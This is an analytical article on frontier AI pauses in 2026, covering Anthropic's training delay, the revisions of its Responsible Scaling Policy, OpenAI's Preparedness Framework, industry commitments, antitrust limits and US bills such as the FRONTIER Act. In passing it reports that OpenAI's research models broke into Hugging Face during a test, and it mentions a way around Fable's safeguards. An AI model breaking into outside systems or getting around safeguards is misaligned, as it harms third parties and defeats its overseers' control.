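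Counting chips works best for pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving customers, because chips spend much of their time generating text in both cases. Checking a waiting period would require records of who used the model and for what. An embedded evaluator with access to those records could check more than an auditor who only counted chips.

### What the pauses cost

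Outsiders can learn something about a company's motives from what it gives up, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, the Associated Press reported. Investors did not panic, but funds that track MSCI's global stock indexes had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding them to those indexes at the end of that day. Anthropic's prospectus, published before the shares began trading, had also disclosed a delay, so investors may already have allowed for the cost.

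The price rise therefore does not show that the delay cost the company nothing, but it does suggest that a company can announce a short delay without frightening investors. If announcing a pause costs little, or is even profitable, a company that does not intend to keep its pause also has a reason to announce one.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that training delays could hold back revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Companies list many risks in such documents to protect themselves, and Anthropic filled about 94 pages with them, but its sales figures make this warning more convincing. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, some customers would keep using its older models, but others could go to Google, which kept releasing models while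 OpenAI and Anthropic held theirs back.

The cost of withholding Mythos is harder to find in Anthropic's accounts. Revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, when the company kept the model from the public for most of the quarter, and by only 45% in the third. It might have grown even faster in the spring if Mythos had been on sale. Amodei's estimate of the lost lead is plausible, but he made it while defending the company's record, and outsiders cannot check it.

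Anthropic could afford a short pause, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A long pause would be harder to afford, because the company has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers since late 2025 and must pay for them whatever happens to its business. Its willingness to delay one run for six weeks is therefore weak evidence that it would stop for a year.

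### Promises to pause if rivals do

A developer can protect itself by promising to pause only if its rivals pause too. Anthropic proposed such a halt in June. According to Fudan University, it would have required well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had earlier explained why the company dropped a promise to stop training. He told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported.

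Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus. He reads it as saying that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but take the other steps to pace AI only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's actions went somewhat further than this stated policy. It disclosed in the prospectus that it had already delayed a training run alone, and in November it announced the waiting period without holding out for other developers to act.

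A conditional promise removes the danger of pausing while everyone else races. Once everyone has paused, however, each developer would still be tempted to cheat, so they would need a way to detect breaches. Such a promise is also easy to make. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June version, arguing that the company would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse to pause.

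The objection is strongest when a pledge requires every rival to join. If five rivals each had an 80% chance of joining and decided independently, the chance of all five joining would be only 33%. A better pledge might take effect once a party named in it confirmed that the developers with most of the computing power had joined. The remaining developers could keep training, so those that paused would have to accept losing some ground to them, but no single company could veto the pause.

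On 30 November OpenAI asked every frontier developer to commit to giving up superintelligence if the alternative was losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the company proposed no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A rival could therefore agree without changing its behavior.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter saying that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

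Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. As of a count on 28 July, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are approximate because the person who made the count took staff numbers from LinkedIn. They are also poor evidence of what most employees believed, since those who did not sign the letter may have agreed with it, disagreed with it or never considered it.

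Critics said the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop on its own, and warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) said these criticisms had merit. The first is a fair criticism of Amodei, who can slow Anthropic down, as he did in November. But neither he nor an ordinary engineer at OpenAI can slow down Google or a Chinese company.

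The signatures suggest that many people inside the companies would prefer joint restraint to an uncontrolled race. In the two-player model, a pause can hold only if the players have that preference. Axios reported that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared an explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers had to coordinate to survive it. Signing a letter is easy, however, so the signatures do not prove that the signatories would accept a long pause.

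### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

Companies that want to coordinate a pause could breach competition law. US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new models for three months, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

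A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors could not justify restricting competition on the ground that competition itself was dangerous.

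Governments have reason to be wary of joint pauses. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and settled the case that year. AI developers could likewise use a joint pause to delay expensive safeguards or protect their existing products from new competitors. A narrow agreement with a specific safety purpose, an end date and outside checks would be easier to defend, but it could still be risky.

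Companies can usually share safety research and develop common test methods with less antitrust risk than they can agree on release dates. Each company may also decide independently to pause, even if its rivals do the same. It is less clear whether a company may publicly promise to pause if others do. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war. A pause for safety is very different from higher prices, but lawyers might still worry that a conditional pledge was an invitation to an illegal agreement.

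The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. If it says it does not, the companies' legal risk falls, but states and private companies could still sue. Congress could reduce the risk further by passing an exemption. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a law that would restrict them all, so OpenAI and Anthropic can campaign jointly for a compulsory pause with much less legal risk than if they agreed between themselves to pause.

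## How developers' earlier safety promises have held

Developers made many safety promises before the pauses of 2026, and enough have come due to compare them with what the companies did. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it had ever had to stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first rulebook of its kind. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse much more likely, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and operate alone. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against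 misuse and theft.

The company wrote, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures", meaning its protections against theft and escape. It would test a model each time its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more calculations, grew fourfold. The tests would be set to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below the danger point. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training. If a model had already become too capable for the safeguards, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

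Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that other companies' dangerous language models would not make dangerous models of its own acceptable. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and said it would consult governments before using that exception.

Anthropic's board could change any of this without outside approval, as long as it first consulted the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company published the change before it took effect.

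### Changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy in October 2024, when it doubled the maximum time between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) also lists the small lapses that the company itself disclosed that month. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

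A new footnote mattered more, because under it Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic made two further changes shortly before it activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It had promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, but in March it replaced this with a promise to review its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, it stopped requiring level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and attackers were more likely to get around a public model's safeguards.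 That may be right, but the company relaxed both requirements just as they were about to become difficult to meet.

### Version 3

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | If safeguards were not ready | How rivals' conduct could change this |
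|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training or delay deployment | Only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic would still pause or restrict deployment | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes no general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if it lags behind rivals that can all show strong safeguards |

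In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead.

Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections. It also added a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and promised to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

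The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic has such a model if AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. METR's estimate of a doubling suggests Anthropic may be close to this threshold, although METR used a different baseline. Crossing it would require a pause only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one could make a good case for its safety. Neither seems likely while several developers are close in capability and keep most of their safety evidence private.

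### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that parts of the old policy had worked. Its engineers had built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because they had to meet level 3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had since required developers to publish safety frameworks.

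But the thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them, particularly when the US government was more interested in competing than in regulating.

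The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that nobody could yet protect model weights from the most capable state attackers. The report said that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, Anthropic might therefore have had to stop for years while others continued. It argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace of AI development and that it could no longer do useful safety research.

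### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral judge of the company, but his argument does not depend on trusting it. He argues that a strict promise is useful if its writers can foresee what will be right later, but otherwise may force a company to take burdensome measures that hardly reduce risk. Karnofsky thought the old policy had already led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights and perhaps neglect more ordinary security.

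Karnofsky also thought the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause, so staff were under great pressure to find that it had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

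He also thought a lone pause could backfire, because if Anthropic stopped before it could convince others of the danger, it would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He did not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he could not specify them well enough in advance to promise one.

Critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable, but complained that people had relied on it. Some said that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. He called the old commitments implied, which is hard to reconcile with the words "we commit to pause training".

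In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, but argued that breaking it made future agreements between companies and governments harder. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic should never have published the old policy and was right to abandon it, but that others should still hold the company accountable.

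Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and later invoking the footnote about rivals, which would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself.

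### What the change cost Anthropic

Anthropic faced no legal penalty, because nobody outside the company had a right to enforce the policy. It received bad press and lost the trust of some people who follow AI safety closely. Its customers and investors do not seem to have minded much. Revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. It might have done better if it had kept the promise, but the damage was clearly not severe.

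Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. During that year the old policy still influenced what the company did, most visibly in its work on filters. Anthropic's internal procedures and concern for its reputation kept the promise in place for a while, but the company gave it up before the time when it expected the promise to become very burdensome.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

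OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

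These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An internal safety group advises on the framework, the company's leaders make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept the clause in its 2025 form, and the company is not known to have used it. It could have reason to do so soon, because it expects other developers to match its models' hacking abilities.

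The same framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "critical" level, until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra, and cited the framework as one reason for its two-week halt in August 2026. This is the best evidence that a written promise can affect what a developer does at an inconvenient time. It isn't conclusive, because the company had just discovered that its models had broken into Hugging Face and might have stopped anyway.

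OpenAI did worse with an earlier promise, which involved no such emergency. In July 2023 it pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research had never received close to that amount, according to people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI had disbanded the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic. OpenAI therefore lost senior staff, but no one could force it to supply the computing power.

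### Scores for the White House promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, helping people identify AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

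*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored 16 companies on whether their public statements showed that they had met each one. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on security for model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

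A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company had no security. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, but they could have published audits or general descriptions without helping thieves. Outsiders cannot rely on a promise they have no way to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both found serious weaknesses in their own security in 2026, so the lack of evidence was reasonable cause for concern.

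### Scores for the Seoul promises

The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were closer to a promise to pause. Sixteen companies agreed at first, and others joined later. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds.

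About a dozen companies had published frameworks by early 2025, but several signatories had not. xAI published a draft just before the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and no one had the power to settle the dispute.

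Publishing a framework does not make it a good one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), compared twelve frameworks with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They used 65 criteria, and the frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. The nonprofit SaferAI, where the researchers work, gave these scores that year:

| Company | Score |
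|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Meta | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| xAI | 18% |

The scores measure what companies wrote, not whether they followed it, and a less demanding standard would have produced higher scores. The most common gaps still matter for a pause. Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or say which capabilities would make them stop development, so most had no such limit to break.

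Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. In July, Anthropic (2026) still listed them among the commitments it was meeting or working towards, although its policy no longer contains an unconditional promise to stop. Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds, but if a company can also move a threshold when it is close to reaching it, the Seoul promise does little to constrain that company. Anthropic's July account describes its own practices and gives no scores, so it cannot replace an updated independent assessment.

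### Short pauses and open-ended promises

Companies have a better record with short pauses. OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks in August, and Anthropic withheld Mythos until it had built more safeguards. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Karnofsky doubted that a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a training run by at least six weeks, although its policy apparently didn't require it to.

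Selection explains part of the difference. Companies usually announce a short pause after they have decided on it, and often after it has begun or even ended, so they know roughly what they will lose and what they want to do with the time. When Anthropic wrote its 2023 promise, it did not know when it would have to stop, for how long, or how close its rivals would be. Such a promise is easy to make but may become very hard to keep, so a company's success with short pauses is weak evidence about whether it will keep a promise like Anthropic's.

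Anthropic took a year to drop its old policy, which suggests that voluntary promises are more reliable over short periods than long ones. If abandoning a public commitment takes months of internal argument, a company may well keep it through a six-week pause. It is much less likely to keep it through a pause of several years in which rivals catch up. Anthropic's delay to pretraining will therefore probably last until January, as announced. Its hold on general releases has no set length and is harder to predict.

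In his November essay, Amodei also made a new promise, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely. Unlike the 2023 policy, which had tests, thresholds and a procedure for stopping, this promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe at the time.

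## What binding regulation can do that a pause cannot

When Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to stop training, nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. A law can give that power to a regulator or a court.

| Function | Voluntary pause | Binding regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching developers who did not volunteer | Covers only the companies that choose it | Covers every developer that meets the legal definition and that the government can reach |
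| Lasting beyond one company's decision | The company can end it at any time | Lasts until lawmakers change it, if officials enforce it |
| Setting the exit condition | The company sets it and judges its own progress | Lawmakers or an agency can set it, and an outsider can judge progress |
| Compelling information | The company chooses what to disclose | A regulator can demand records, tests and incident reports |
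| Penalising breach | Lost reputation and staff | Fines, court orders and sometimes prison |
| Giving a right of appeal | None for customers who lose access | A hearing or court review, usually for the developer only |
| Acting fast | Hours or days | Often years to pass a law, but sometimes only hours to use one |

Binding regulation can cover developers that reject voluntary commitments. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the EU's AI Act still applies to the models it offers there. Regulators have much less power over weights that people have already downloaded, or over a developer that neither works nor sells in their territory.

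A law binds a company even when the company no longer wants to comply, but officials have to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to test every frontier model in time.

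Compulsory disclosure matters most for companies that would rather not cooperate. METR could study Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access, whereas the European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models. Similarly, penalties matter most for companies that care little about their reputation. In the earlier example of two rivals, a fine would work as well as an equally large loss of reputation.

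A pause is much quicker to start than binding regulation. OpenAI suspended risky work on its research computers immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A company can also be more precise, because it knows which training environments are flawed and can stop one run without a hearing. But governments can act quickly when they already have the power. In June 2026 Anthropic received a US order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was switching off two models.

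### What existing laws cover

Four of the main laws and regulations on frontier AI work as follows:

| Law | Whom it covers | Stage it mainly reaches | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Sale or release in the EU, with some duties during development | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
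| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Release and internal use | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same developers as in California | Much the same as in California | 1 January 2027 |
| China's measures on generative AI | Companies offering generative AI services to the public in China | Before public release | August 2023 |

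None of them expressly lets a government stop a training run.

The EU's law has the strongest formal powers of the three Western laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which in effect lets it impose a release pause. But these powers concern the European market, and the Act exempts research and development on models before they reach it. Signatories to the code of practice go further by agreeing to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company proposes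 its own standard of acceptability.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company wrote a pause into its framework and then secretly ignored it, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore have fined Anthropic under SB 53 for secretly breaking a promise like the one it made in 2023, but not for openly dropping it. The law also covers internal deployment, requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, by default every three months. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

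New York's legislature originally wanted to forbid developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have given the state its clearest power to keep a dangerous model off the market, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office.

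In China, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering many public AI services, and the filing works much like an approval. Reviewers pay close attention to political content. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese lab could fail to get a model approved and still use it to build the next one.

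### Washington's restrictions in June 2026

The United States relied on a voluntary system until officials decided that two models were too dangerous for it. President Trump had planned to sign a broad executive order on AI on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

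The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order signed on 2 June 2026, directed officials to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

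Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the legal analysis in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

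The voluntary framework was not ready later that month, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that Sam Altman had told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

The government had shown that it could force a release pause without a new AI law, but its process was poor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials were reacting to a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's reasons. Anthropic still supported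 a power to block unsafe models, if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

OpenAI also complied while objecting to the precedent. CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports the company's concern that such a process would keep the best tools from cybersecurity professionals and others. According to Gold, companies did not know which agency was in charge, because one instruction had come from the Commerce Department and the other from the White House.

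### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill that would replace improvisation with a fixed procedure. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, and so could stop a training run as well as a release.

The bill places more duties on larger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release it. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire a licensed outside organisation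 to continuously assess their safety. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), sets a strict timetable. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, the developer has until day 10 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, or by day 40 at the latest. The provisional order lapses by day 45. A final order issued just before then can last until about day 135. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time but must make a new finding each time.

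Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift an order. None of the companies' own pauses in 2026 gave outsiders a comparable right to know when and why the pause would end.

An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer could not escape the order by renaming an updated model.

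A developer can appeal, but except on constitutional grounds it must wait for a final order before going to court. Until then, the Secretary must justify the provisional order only at a hearing run by the Secretary's own department. The developer could therefore lose up to 45 days, slightly more than Anthropic's six-week training delay, before a judge reviewed the decision. That is a serious loss if the Secretary is wrong, though a court could hardly examine complex evidence quickly enough in an emergency.

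Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day. A company that defied an order for 90 days might owe $900 million for one continuing violation, less than 1% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. The fine alone might not deter such a company, but a court could also order it to comply, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

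The main limitation is that the catastrophic risk must be imminent, meaning present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in probably did not meet that test, because the models obtained only a limited amount of private data. Faster AI research would be even harder to fit into the definition. The Secretary could intervene in an emergency but would have no general power to set the pace of development.

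The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If another official tried something like the June export order for that reason, the developer could sue. This protects companies from arbitrary action, but it leaves the decision to one person. Mowshowitz worries in *AI #179 Part 2* that nobody could enforce the bill's other duties if the official responsible for them were uninterested, because the bill permanently prevents states from imposing similar duties.

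Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He had hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), but in early December the bill was still far from becoming law.

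### Kill switches, data centres and a ban on superintelligence

Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's research model was unreleased, and the break-in began in a test.

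The bill also applies only if a system earned at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year. Mowshowitz notes that a new model would therefore be exempt on its first day, when he thinks it is most dangerous. Lawmakers could easily fix this by basing the threshold on the company's total revenue instead.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. The bill would limit the growth of computing power and so reduce the overhang, but developers could still train models in their existing data centres.

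Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Sanders, with Representative Greg Casar, has also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Such a law would have to define superintelligence so that inspectors could recognise it before anyone built it.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed a law that would give the government broader powers than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. It would have five parts:

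- Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
- Developers would admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would observe a waiting period, perhaps of 60 to 90 days at first.
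- Developers would have to improve their safeguards as their models became more capable. The government could block training or deployment if capabilities passed set limits first.

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had asked for a narrower power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. He compared frontier AI to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. Unlike an aircraft, which is mostly dangerous once it flies, an AI model can do harm in testing, as several did that summer. By November he wanted the power to cover training and internal use as well.

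The fifth principle closely resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. A law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, which would remove much of the company's objection to stopping alone.

The proposal is still an outline and doesn't settle how capable a model must be to trigger each rule or which safeguards are good enough. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that the government could block a model only through a defined administrative process, but the strength of that process would depend on details such as deadlines and who bears the burden of proof. Amodei would let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also argued that voluntary commitments such as the White House's accord on superintelligence are not enough, because one company that backs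 out can endanger the public.

### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Many critics think Amodei wants regulation because it would help Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have argued more broadly that compliance costs protect established firms. A company with thousands of employees can afford lawyers and auditors, while a small rival may have to spend its research money on compliance. Regulators also need technical advice, and the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them.

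HotAir goes further, claiming that the supposedly independent evaluators belong to the same network of funders, friends and former colleagues as Anthropic's leaders. If so, a law requiring every developer to admit those evaluators would give Anthropic's allies influence over its competitors.

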